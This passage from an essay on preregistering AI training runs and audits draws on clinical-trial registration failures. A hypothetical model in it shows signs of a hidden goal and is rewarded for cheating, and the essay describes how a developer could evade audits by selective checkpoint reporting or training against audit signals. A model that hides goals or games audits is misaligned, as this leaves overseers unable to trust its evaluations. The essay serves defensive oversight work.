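This share has barely changed since. The 2019 study found a changed primary outcome in 33% of the 389 trials with clear and timely registrations. A 2024 study of gastroenterology journals, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, found a major discrepancy in 27% of 285 trials. The most common was a different time of measurement, which accounted for 42% of the trials with a discrepancy. Some of these changes may be harmless, but a researcher who picks the time point after seeing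 the data can pick the one when the treatment looked best, just as a developer who picks a checkpoint after seeing the audits can pick the one with the best results.

A group at Oxford tried to correct such discrepancies as they appeared. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) read all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they found the outcomes set before it began, using the protocol (the detailed plan) if it was public and the registry entry if not. They searched the article for each outcome. If the article declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported.

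Even on this basis, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Researchers also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new, and declared only about 14% of all the outcomes they added.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 80% of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all of theirs online, but they received only seven between them, too few to show much.

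Some of the editors' objections were reasonable. The editors of *Annals* argued that registry entries are often vague or out of date, that plans sometimes turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They had reviewed the disputed trials and found nothing that would change how the trials should be interpreted. Goldacre and colleagues did not try to judge whether the changes misled anyone about a treatment. But their complaint was that researchers hadn't disclosed the changes, and the editors' argument is not an answer to that. The editors of the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although the articles reported several unplanned ones.

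Other editors thought checking was someone else's job. *JAMA* suggested that errors in a registration were more a matter for the people who run the registry. The *New England Journal* said any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and protocol. The Oxford team spent between one and seven hours per trial doing this, with a second researcher and a senior academic repeating the work. They still made mistakes, though only two are known among 756 discrepancies.

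The same thing could easily happen to a developer's record. Suppose Larkfield published its registration of Wren and a full list of audits. The nineteen failures would be public, but a busy reviewer might read only the summary of the one that passed. Someone needs the time to compare the documents and the standing to get a correction published.

### Results that never appear

FDAAA's requirement to post results is the trial rule that most resembles a duty to report every audit. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, followed all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the Final Rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results within the one-year limit for 41% of them, and for 64% when late results were included. Universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside industry did worse than companies.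 Compliance was not improving, which DeVito and colleagues attributed to a lack of enforcement. The team had already found a similar failure on the European register (InSight+, *Reporting trial results*).

In April 2026, FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the law still had no posted results. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026), a post by the trial transparency campaign group TranspariMED, reports that an independent tracker put the share at 21.5%. The figures differ because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. Neither figure shows how much has changed since 2020, because sponsors have since had more time to post late results for older trials.

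After five years, 19% of the trials in the California study still had no results in a registry, journal article or conference abstract. In the European Union, sponsors must post results within a year or risk a fine. Yet Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, of the trials that ended in France in 2021, only 21% of public-sector trials had results in a registry within three years, compared with 69% of private-sector ones.

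Companies' better record is mildly encouraging for a scheme aimed at AI developers, which are also large firms with legal departments, but it may show only that companies have staff whose job is to meet deadlines. Posted results can also be late or incomplete. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the average time to posting for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 was still over the legal limit.

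Some trials can leave their results unreported without breaking the law. ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of them fall outside FDAAA's requirements. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 trials were overdue for results by the standards of good practice in October 2020, and the study's tracker counted four of them as legally required to report. The true number was probably higher, because a US court had ruled in February 2020 that the duty also applied to older trials.

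Sponsors can also put off the deadline by never declaring a trial finished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) cites earlier research showing that some researchers deliberately left completed trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. A developer could do the same by describing an abandoned branch as paused.

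### Enforcement

The FDA starts enforcement with a warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor doesn't act, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem. After that it can impose a fine. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* puts the maximum at $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding. The law allows further fines for each day a violation continues after the 30 days. The government can also withhold federal grants.

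The FDA has rarely gone beyond warnings. By April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). In July, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* notices page still listed eight formal notices, none with a fine. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

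Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-led campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored a formal notice. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA responded in 2024 by agreeing to make its pre-notices public but refusing to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

In March 2026 the FDA sent automated reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, which had suggested this approach, expects hundreds of missing results to appear because similar nudges have worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition, worried that the reminders might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania called for fines.

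The right remedy depends partly on why results go missing. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers specialising in FDA matters, say that in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion about who is responsible. Sometimes the sponsor no longer exists. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, where researchers gain little from writing up a treatment that failed. Reminders should help with carelessness, but a company that wants to hide a result will probably ignore them. An outsider who sees only an empty results field can't tell whether the result was neglected or hidden.

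The wording of the law makes enforcement harder. According to TranspariMED, the FDA has to search each trial's files to decide whether the law applies, so it can't simply work through a list of overdue results. Rules for AI training could have the same problem. For example, when Larkfield restarted pretraining from its last good checkpoint, that could have counted as a new run or as a continuation of the old one. If a regulator needs internal engineering records to decide which, it will struggle to show that anything is missing.

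Outside pressure has filled some of the gap. Goldacre (*How to Get All Trials Reported*, 2015) argued for public audits that identify who has and hasn't reported, and his Oxford group later built a website that ranks sponsors by compliance. Such audits work because the registry is public and each entry names someone responsible. If Larkfield held its registration in escrow, only the escrow holder could audit it this way.

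### Whether registration changed the results

Registration may do a lot of good even though people often break its rules. The most striking evidence that it does comes from large heart trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements that a US government institute funded between 1970 and 2012. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, and only 2 of them (8%) found such a benefit.

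Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration stopped researchers from choosing their best outcome after seeing the data. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the rate before 2000.

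Many other things changed around 2000, however, and Kaplan and Irvin examine several of them:

- **Tougher comparisons.** If later trials had tested treatments against effective drugs instead of placebos, benefits would have been harder to find. But the share using placebos hardly changed, at 60% before and 64% after.
- **Industry money.** Nearly all of the later trials had some support from industry. This would be expected to produce more positive results, so it can't easily explain the decline.
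- **Weaker drugs.** Fewer good heart drugs were in development. But nearly all the trials tested treatments that had already been studied.
- **Better ordinary care.** Patients in both arms of a trial now receive better treatment, which leaves less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the trend.
- **Closer supervision.** The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. This may have made the later trials more rigorous in ways unrelated to registration.

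Kaplan and Irvin say that their data can't show causation, and their list of trials gives another reason for caution. They counted a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, but 18 of the 25 had first received funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of these were probably registered after they had begun. Such an entry shows that the researchers named their outcome before publishing, but not that they named it before seeing any data.

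*Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture*, a smaller study, compared journals instead of time periods. Among its 71 trials, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 34% of articles in journals that required registration and 58% of articles in other journals. The difference is in the same direction but only just reached statistical significance, and stricter journals may attract more careful researchers.

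Registration therefore has a much better record as a way to detect broken rules than as a deterrent, for which the evidence is suggestive but weak. Mathieu and colleagues could find 46 changed outcomes because the researchers had written down what they planned. They could not check for such changes in the 89 trials that were never registered.

### The same failures in AI training

Each of these failures has an equivalent for a model developer. The examples below are hypothetical because no frontier developer is known to register its training runs this way.

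| Failure | What it would look like at Larkfield | Could a reviewer see it in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Never registered | Larkfield trains a third reinforcement-learning run without declaring it | Only if it releases a checkpoint from that run |
| Registered late | It files its plan after the first ten audits have failed | Yes, if someone else dated both the plan and the audits |
| Vaguely registered | It promises to audit "representative checkpoints" with "suitable tools" | Yes, as soon as it files |
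| Outcome switched | It planned to count scores below 4 as clean, but raises the limit to 6 after seeing the scores | Yes, by comparing the report with the plan |
| Results withheld | It declares twenty audits and reports one | Yes, as a gap in the list |
| Discrepancy visible but unchecked | It publishes all twenty results, and nobody reads past the summary | Yes, but nobody looks |

Vague registration would be the easiest failure to prevent, because a registry could refuse any entry that doesn't name the checkpoints, the tools and the threshold. The Seoul commitment to assess risks "as appropriate" would be refused under that rule. Detecting late registration requires only a trustworthy date. Detecting switched or withheld results requires someone to compare what was reported with what was registered, which medical journals mostly failed to do.

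An undeclared run is the most serious case, because one that produced only failures would leave no gap in the record.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Medical researchers can look for missing trials because other people know about them. An ethics committee approves each trial, hospitals host it, and patients sign consent forms. Before registration was compulsory, *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004) started with the trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995, so it didn't rely on the people running the trials to say which ones existed. It then compared each trial's protocol with the results published later.

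The list a study starts from determines which failures it can find. Mathieu and colleagues started from published articles, so they could find published trials that had never been registered but would miss any unpublished trial. DeVito and colleagues looked for missing results among trials in the registry, which excluded unregistered trials. Finding a trial that was neither registered nor published requires a third list, such as ethics committees' files.

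For AI models, outsiders have a list of releases and could have a list of registrations, but nothing like the ethics committees' files. If a branch ran for two days on Larkfield's own computers, only a handful of its engineers might know about it. Any estimate of undeclared training would have to come from insiders or from traces such as computing power use. So the low rate of unregistered trials in the 2019 study offers little reassurance about AI, since the study covered only published trials in a field where trials are hard to conceal.

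Training plans also change far more often than trial plans. A trial usually follows one protocol for years, and its researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval for a significant change. Larkfield fixed a grader, abandoned a line of training and started two more branches during a single stage of Wren's development. If it filed an amendment each time, reviewers might face hundreds for one model and could easily miss an important change to the audit threshold among routine repairs. Larkfield could file only major amendments, but it would then be the one deciding which changes counted as major.

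The COMPare results are discouraging because medical researchers failed to declare most of their added outcomes, even though they had only a few to declare. But they had to write these declarations by hand. Training software already records settings and saves checkpoints automatically, so it could file routine entries without anyone having to remember. That would help with the missed deadlines and staff turnover that Wicks and Clissold describe. An engineer would still have to explain why a branch began, and might do so carelessly or dishonestly.

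Medicine also leaves much of its selection unregistered. A drug company may screen thousands of compounds in the laboratory and discard nearly all of them, and no trial registry lists the failures. Doctors can tolerate this because the chosen compound is then tested again on patients, and lucky laboratory results don't improve its chances in that test. By this reasoning, Larkfield could discard as many candidate models as it liked, as long as it registered one final audit of the chosen model before running the audit.

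That scheme would be much less demanding, but a fresh audit corrects only for luck, not for a blind spot it shares with the earlier ones. Drug trials rarely have this problem, since choosing a drug for its promising results in a dish doesn't make a false positive more likely in a trial that counts deaths. The more the final audit resembles those the developer used along the way, the more of the earlier selection needs to be on record.

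AI developers could offer better evidence than medical researchers in one respect, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change and can be tested again later. Nobody can go back and measure an outcome that a trial failed to record, because the patients have left and their illnesses have changed. If Larkfield keeps all 36 checkpoints, an auditor could test the discarded ones years later with tools that didn't exist when Wren was trained, and could check whether Larkfield reported the failures and the single pass accurately.

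## What a developer would declare before training

A registration for Wren would state what counts as a run, branch or checkpoint, how many of each Larkfield plans, and which checkpoints it will audit. It would also state the audit method, the passing score, the rule for choosing a release, the response to a failure, and who keeps the document. No frontier developer is known to file anything like this. Researchers have tried most of these elements when testing finished models, and found that loose wording easily undermines them.

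### Runs, branches and checkpoints

The numbers in a registration are hard to interpret unless the developer defines what it is counting. A simple rule would settle cases like Larkfield's restart during pretraining. A restart with the same data, settings and reward would continue the run, and a change to any of them would start a branch. Under this rule, the engineers would have started a branch if they had skipped the batch of text that caused the errors.

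Larkfield also needs a rule for which checkpoints count, because training software often saves copies of the weights in case a machine fails, and most of them don't matter later. It could count every copy that anyone tests or that it keeps for more than a week. It should also count any model its engineers make by averaging several checkpoints, since that model doesn't belong to any single run.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) provide a template for experiments on language models that don't exist yet. It calls for criteria precise enough that a third party could decide whether any new model qualifies, which they warn is harder than it looks. Larkfield's definitions should meet the same standard, so that an outsider with its logs would arrive at the same count.

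Larkfield then states how many runs and checkpoints it plans. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, did something similar on a small scale. It limited in advance the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. A developer might declare an enormous number to avoid having to amend it later, but would have less reason to do so if the pass rule became stricter as the declared number of audits rose.

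Only the number of candidates the developer audits matters for the pass rule. The four models Larkfield dropped for weak coding gave it no chance of a false pass. But an unofficial look with the audit's tools could produce one, so it should count as an audit. *PREP-Eval*, an AI evaluation protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, suggests specifying up front which tests will track progress during development and which are for the final model. If Larkfield divided its interpretability tools this way, it would record every use of a tool reserved for the final model.

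### Choosing the checkpoints to audit

If Larkfield promised to audit ten checkpoints without saying which, it could wait until training ended, look for signs of trouble before the audit, and give reviewers the ten that seemed cleanest.

A rule, such as every second checkpoint or the last five of each run, takes away that choice. An interval rule also adds audits if a run goes on longer than planned, although the total is then uncertain. But under any such rule, the engineers know which checkpoints the auditors will open and could time a round of corrective training to finish just before one of them. The rule may also skip the checkpoint that Larkfield wants to release, so the registration should require an audit of that one in any case.

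If the auditors draw checkpoints at random after training, nobody can prepare particular ones for inspection. Larkfield must fix the full list before the draw, and the random numbers must come from a source it doesn't control, such as a public lottery. The draw can still miss a checkpoint or a whole branch. If the auditors drew ten of Wren's 36 reinforcement-learning checkpoints, they would have an 83% chance of getting at least one from a given branch of five, but only a 28% chance of getting a given checkpoint.

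A sensible registration would probably combine these methods. Larkfield would audit by rule, include the release candidate, and state the resulting number. An outside auditor would then repeat a few audits on checkpoints drawn at random, mainly to check whether Larkfield reports its own results accurately.

### The audit method

Small choices about how to run a test can greatly change its result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models. In a follow-up experiment, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on several benchmarks. Scoring answers with a keyword rule instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Larkfield's entry therefore has to specify the tools and their versions, the investigating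 model, the number and form of the conversations, the judge, and the passing score.

Without such an entry, two tests run in good faith can produce a dispute that nobody can settle. Dreben describes such a dispute over VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Google reported in September 2025 that it had found no detectable memorisation of training data in its own test. In May 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that adversarial prompts made the model reproduce 7.6% of 15,000 targeted sequences exactly. Both results can be right, because the tests differ and neither side had committed to one in advance. Dreben wants publishers to name, at release, the tests they would accept as refuting their claim.

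People who test AI systems often don't state the threshold for passing. A Singapore testing programme asks participants to publish their thresholds, but the developer of a tool that timestamps thresholds before tests checked 29 published case studies from the programme and could work out the decision rule in only three. The check is reported on Manifund's *PRML* page, which seeks funding for the tool.

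Even careful researchers leave gaps in the first draft of a plan. A review of the original plan for *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, found five choices left open. The researchers settled them in a second version before testing the models reserved for confirmation. They also named a replacement in case one of those models proved unusable. Larkfield would benefit from having a hostile reader search its draft for loopholes before filing it.

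### A stricter pass rule for more candidates

Suppose reviewers will accept a 5% chance that a developer with only unsound candidates gets a false pass. If the developer audits one candidate, the false-pass rate b can be 5%. If it audits ten independent candidates, b must satisfy:

1 − (1 − b)^10 = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.5%

Dividing 5% by ten gives almost the same answer. This shortcut also works for checkpoints that resemble each other, because the chance of at least one false pass cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, though it is stricter than necessary when the checkpoints are closely related. For twenty candidates, the limit is about 0.25% each.

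Current audits fall far short of this. Larkfield could try to make up the difference by auditing each candidate several times and requiring it to pass every audit. The table shows how many audits Larkfield would need if their errors were independent, and how often a sound candidate would pass them all if it had a 90% chance of passing each one.

| Miss rate of one audit | Audits needed to reach 0.5% | Chance that a sound candidate passes them all |
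|---|---|---|
| 10% (the essay's assumption) | 3 | 73% |
| 42% (best AuditBench tool) | 7 | 48% |
| 64.5% (ordinary chat) | 13 | 25% |
| 78% (average tool, hardest models) | 22 | 10% |

In the top row, repeating the audit works very well. If one candidate in ten is sound, a candidate that passes once is 50% likely to be sound, and one that passes three times is 99% likely to be. With a weak audit, the developer would reject nearly all its sound candidates.

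Repeating an audit doesn't protect against flaws its tools can't detect. Suppose an audit still misses 10% of unsound candidates, and half of the missed candidates have a flaw it can't detect. However often Larkfield repeats the audit, about 5% of unsound candidates will pass, so among ten unsound candidates there is a 40% chance of at least one false pass. After three clean results, a candidate is 62% likely to be sound, instead of the 99% it would be if the repeats were independent. Audits by different teams using different tools would be closer to independent than repeats of the same audit.

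Larkfield would also have to show that its pass rule keeps the false-pass rate to 0.5%. To be 95% confident of this, it would need to run the full audit on about 600 independent models with planted flaws and pass none of them. A perfect score on AuditBench's 56 models would show only that the false-pass rate was below about 5%, and only for flaws like the planted ones.

### Budgeting for an unknown number of tests

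Dividing 5% by the number of audits requires knowing that number in advance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) deals with a process that may go on testing indefinitely. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test, so they have to limit how often the program accepts a change that isn't an improvement.

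They start with a fixed error budget, δ, for the whole process. Before each test, the program reserves part of the budget, and the size of that part sets how strong the evidence must be. One of their schedules gives test number k this share:

δ / [k(k + 1)]

The shares of an endless series of tests add up to δ. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement therefore stays at or below 5%, even if each proposal depends on earlier results. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their shares, and restarting the program must not reset the count. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI research agents, has the same rule for incomplete audits.

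Wu and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier. They trained three branches from the current model at different learning rates, chose the best on development data, and tested it against its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The chosen branch was 11.9 percentage points more accurate, so it replaced the parent. They then trained three branches from the new model. The best of these was 0.43 points more accurate than its parent on development data, but the gain disappeared in the test, so they rejected the branch. These two tests show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to show how often it makes mistakes.

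The drawback is that later tests miss real improvements. In one of their calculations, a test limited to 512 samples had a 29% chance of detecting a modest improvement at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test. In some of their simulations, ordinary tests at 5% each also produced no false acceptances and needed fewer samples.

Larkfield could adopt the budget, but the guarantee would be weaker than it is for the image classifier. The classifier's tests use fresh random draws, so their error rate is known even after many rounds of changes. An interpretability audit has no known error rate, and the audit may become less reliable once the engineers have read its reports.

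### Release, failure and custody

If several checkpoints pass, choosing the one with the best audit score would tend to favour a lucky one, so the release rule might select the one with the highest coding score instead. Larkfield could also choose its candidate by coding score before any audit, which would leave one audit with a limit of 5%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* likewise requires the registered rule to settle which result the agent will submit before anyone reveals the final scores. If Larkfield's candidate failed the audit, the next one would need its own share of the budget.

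In the entry on failures, Larkfield should state whether it may discard a candidate, repair the cause or train against the audit signal, and when it will give up. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) is a good example, because its researchers wrote down in advance what would follow if each test failed. All three tests in the opening stage failed, and each failure shaped the next stage. The researchers had also ruled out lowering a threshold or adding random seeds after seeing data. A developer should face some penalty for ignoring the entry. Under the protocol in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), for example, an undisclosed departure from the plan voids the registered test.

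Finally, someone has to hold the document. Publishing it in full would let anyone check it but could reveal Larkfield's training plans to competitors. Carro and colleagues allow a registration to be private or public, and suggest that evaluators might share it with a secure third party or a review board. If plans were held in escrow, Larkfield could file several and later open whichever matched its results. A public index of how many sealed plans each developer has filed, and when, would make that obvious.

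### Wren's registration and an amendment

Larkfield's registration might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Any change to data, settings or reward starts a branch. A checkpoint is any copy or average of the weights that someone tests or that Larkfield keeps for more than a week. |
| Planned training | Six fine-tuning runs. The two models best at coding go on to reinforcement-learning runs A and B, with ten checkpoints each. |
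| Audited set | The last five checkpoints of each run, ten in total. An outside auditor repeats the audit on the release candidate and on two others drawn at random. |
| Audit method | An AI investigator with the interpretability tools listed in an annex holds 200 conversations with each checkpoint. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. |
| Pass threshold | Every transcript scores below 4. |
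| Error budget | 5% in total: 0.25% for each of the ten planned audits, and 2.5% in reserve. |
| Release rule | The checkpoint with the highest coding score among those that pass. |
| After a failure | No training on audit results. Larkfield may discard the checkpoint, or repair a named cause and start a branch after filing an amendment. Once the reserve is gone, it releases nothing under this registration. |
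| Custody | An escrow holder keeps the document and publishes it when Wren is released, or after a year if it isn't. |

The error budget would be the hardest entry for Larkfield to meet today. Larkfield would need about 1,200 models with planted flaws to verify a false-pass rate of 0.25%. For now, a developer could state the miss rate it has measured and leave reviewers to calculate the rest.

Larkfield's first amendment would record the faulty grader and replace the last five checkpoints of run B with the last five of the new branch. That wouldn't affect the number of audits. The next amendment would come after all ten audits had failed, and it matters much more. Suppose the engineers decided to repair the cause:

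| Amendment 2 | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Start branches C and D from halfway points of run A and the earlier branch. Save five checkpoints on each and audit all ten. |
| Reason | All ten planned audits found signs of a hidden goal. The engineers traced it to a set of training tasks and have removed them. |
| Results already seen | All ten audit reports. |
| Effect on the pass rule | Ten more audits at 0.25% each, which use up the reserve. The threshold stays at 4. |
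| Earlier version | Remains readable. Amendment 2 replaces only the entries on planned training and the audited set. |

The line about results already seen comes from *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), in which anyone proposing an amendment states whether they had seen the relevant results. If they had, the researchers must report the results under both the old and new rules. A reviewer of Wren would learn from this line that the engineers had read ten reports from the same audit before their repair, and could treat the eventual pass more cautiously.

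### What researchers preregister now

The existing preregistrations described here all specify in advance how researchers will evaluate or analyse something, and none commits a frontier developer to a list of training runs.

PREP-Eval, the most complete protocol, has six phases. Evaluators file their goals, methods and plan at the end of the third, before they collect data. In the last phase, they add the final report and explain any departures from the plan. Carro and colleagues apply it to six example evaluations, but five reconstruct existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. They concede that it probably doesn't cover everything a large laboratory must do to evaluate a frontier model.

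Thomas and colleagues tested whether registration can stop researchers from adjusting a language model's instructions until it gives the answer they want. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and presumably none were. On 25 March 2026 they registered 11 setups for running the model and a rule for choosing the next suitable model to be released. Seven of the setups had produced a false finding on the previous model. Six of those seven did not produce one on the new model, Grok 4.20.

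The method works because nobody can tune a setup to a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer that registers before training also commits before the model exists, but it then builds the model. Larkfield could therefore adjust Wren to suit the registered audit, whereas Thomas and colleagues had no influence over Grok.

Lu, Zhu and Li's *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) shows how a registration can accommodate constant revision. They studied how scoring choices affect comparisons between models, and found that switching to a revised answer key could reverse the order of two systems whose predictions hadn't changed. Their record contains 147 timestamped amendments, each with a one-line summary. They kept the predictions that failed, and labelled findings outside the original plan, including that reversal, as exploratory. A reader can therefore see what they decided late,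 though the record is long.

Preregistration is still unusual in AI research. Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected public documentation for 635 AI benchmarks and found that the field for a preregistration link was empty for all of them, though some may have been preregistered without a link. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has reported using preregistration in its own work. But *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues that preregistration should be mandatory, confirms that AI research venues don't require it.

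*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of frontier developers specify their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results, so that they can't fit their conclusions to early findings. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators also state how rare a failure their test could detect. Neither proposal would reveal how many candidates a developer had discarded before the audit.

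Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. In a safety audit, this freedom is mostly compatible with a fixed plan. The registration could allow any number of unplanned tests as long as they can only turn a pass into a failure, because such tests can't add false passes.

### Plans that change during training

A serious objection from developers is that they can't plan post-training, because they decide what to do next by looking at what has just happened. Larkfield didn't foresee the faulty grader or the ten failed audits. If it had kept to its original plan, it would have gone on rewarding Wren for cheating.

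In response to a similar complaint, Carro and colleagues say that preregistration allows changes and only shows which decisions came first. That answers the fear of being locked in, but not the worry that reviewers would learn very little from a plan that changes every week. Carro and colleagues also admit that their protocol is a poor fit for purely exploratory work and very short timelines, and parts of post-training involve both.

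Staged registration would let Larkfield file each part of its plan once it knows enough to specify it. It could file its definitions and error budget before post-training, the number of checkpoints before each run, and the audit details before the first audit. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting unusual graphs, used staged registration. Its researchers registered the state of their files at four milestones between 13 and 16 October 2026, and made the registrations public when the first version of the paper appeared. Filing can be quick. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, one test began 18 seconds after the researchers committed its rules.

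The drawback is that there is no full plan at the start, so Larkfield can write the rules for a later stage after seeing the results of an earlier one. It might also give itself a new 5% budget for each stage. If it did so after the first ten failures, the chance of a false pass over both stages would be nearly 10%, and over ten such stages it would be 40%. A single 5% budget therefore has to cover all the stages. Another weakness is the dating of changes made between stages. The graph researchers recorded amendments between milestones in a private repository, so outsiders have to rely on the team's own records for those dates.

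Larkfield could instead file one full registration and amend it as often as it likes, as long as every change stays visible. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how AI models' personas drift during long coding sessions, locked a separate amendment before collecting data for each extension to new companies' models. Reviewers would have a full plan to compare with what happened, but the plan would no longer bind Larkfield, which could replace all of it one amendment at a time. Medical researchers could also amend their plans freely, and they often didn't declare the changes.

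Frequent amendments also take up reviewers' time. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of methods for crediting individual steps in a model's work, includes an index showing which version of the plan governs each analysis. Larkfield could provide the same for each audit. It could also restrict changes to a few fields. After the first audit result, for example, Larkfield might have to report every checkpoint under the old threshold as well as any new one. Reviewers could then skim routine entries and concentrate on amendments that add candidates or alter the audit after someone has seen a result.

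## Committing to checkpoints with hashes and public logs

A registration states which checkpoints Larkfield will save and audit. Reviewers also need to know that the files Larkfield hands over later are the ones it saved at the time, and that it hasn't quietly dropped any from the list. Cryptography handles the first problem well, using methods that web browsers already rely on, but solves only part of the second.

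### What a hash fixes and what it hides

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of almost any size into a short string of fixed length, which NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* calls a message digest. SHA-256, one of the standard's functions, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one sentence or all of Wren's weights.

A commitment needs two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines for audits of AI models. It must be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the file from it, and binding, meaning that the developer can't later open it to a different file. Opening a commitment means handing over the file so that others can recompute the digest.

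A commitment is binding only if the hash function is strong enough. A year before the vote, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, announced that a games console had told them the result, and published a hash of their prediction. They had used MD5, an older function with a known weakness that let them give documents naming different winners the same hash, so they could later reveal whichever was right. De Weger (2007), in *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, pointed out that the same method works on any two programs. If a developer could do this with checkpoints, they could prepare a sound one and an unsound one with the same hash, and show auditors the sound one. Since Wren's record may have to last for years, Larkfield could hash each file with two different functions, in case someone breaks one of them.

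A hash hides a model's weights because nobody can guess billions of numbers, but the contents of a small file can be guessed. If Larkfield committed to an audit score between 1 and 10, anyone could hash all ten possible scores and see which one matched. Larkfield can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random string that it hashes together with the file and reveals only when it opens the commitment. A salt also stops outsiders from noticing that two entries are the same file. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which concerns proof of who owns a model, recommends such a random value and a fixed way of encoding the contents. The encoding matters because the same weights saved in another format would have a different digest.

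Larkfield has to hash the optimiser's stored data and the model's settings as well as the weights. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, stores a record of recent adjustments that is needed to resume training exactly from a checkpoint. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a tool that lists every file in a model's folder with its hash, then signs the list. When someone deletes the configuration file from a small model, verification fails even though the weights are unchanged. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because Larkfield could then combine the weights of one checkpoint with the settings of another.

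### Eight checkpoints under one hash

Larkfield could publish a digest for every checkpoint, or use a Merkle tree to publish a single digest for all of them. With the tree, it can later prove that a particular checkpoint was included without revealing the others.

Suppose eight checkpoints have the digests h1 to h8. Larkfield joins them in pairs and hashes each pair to get h12, h34, h56 and h78. It repeats this to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes those two together to get the root, which it publishes.

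If an auditor later asks for checkpoint 3, Larkfield hands over the files and the salt, along with three sibling digests: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then works up the tree:

| Step | What the auditor hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
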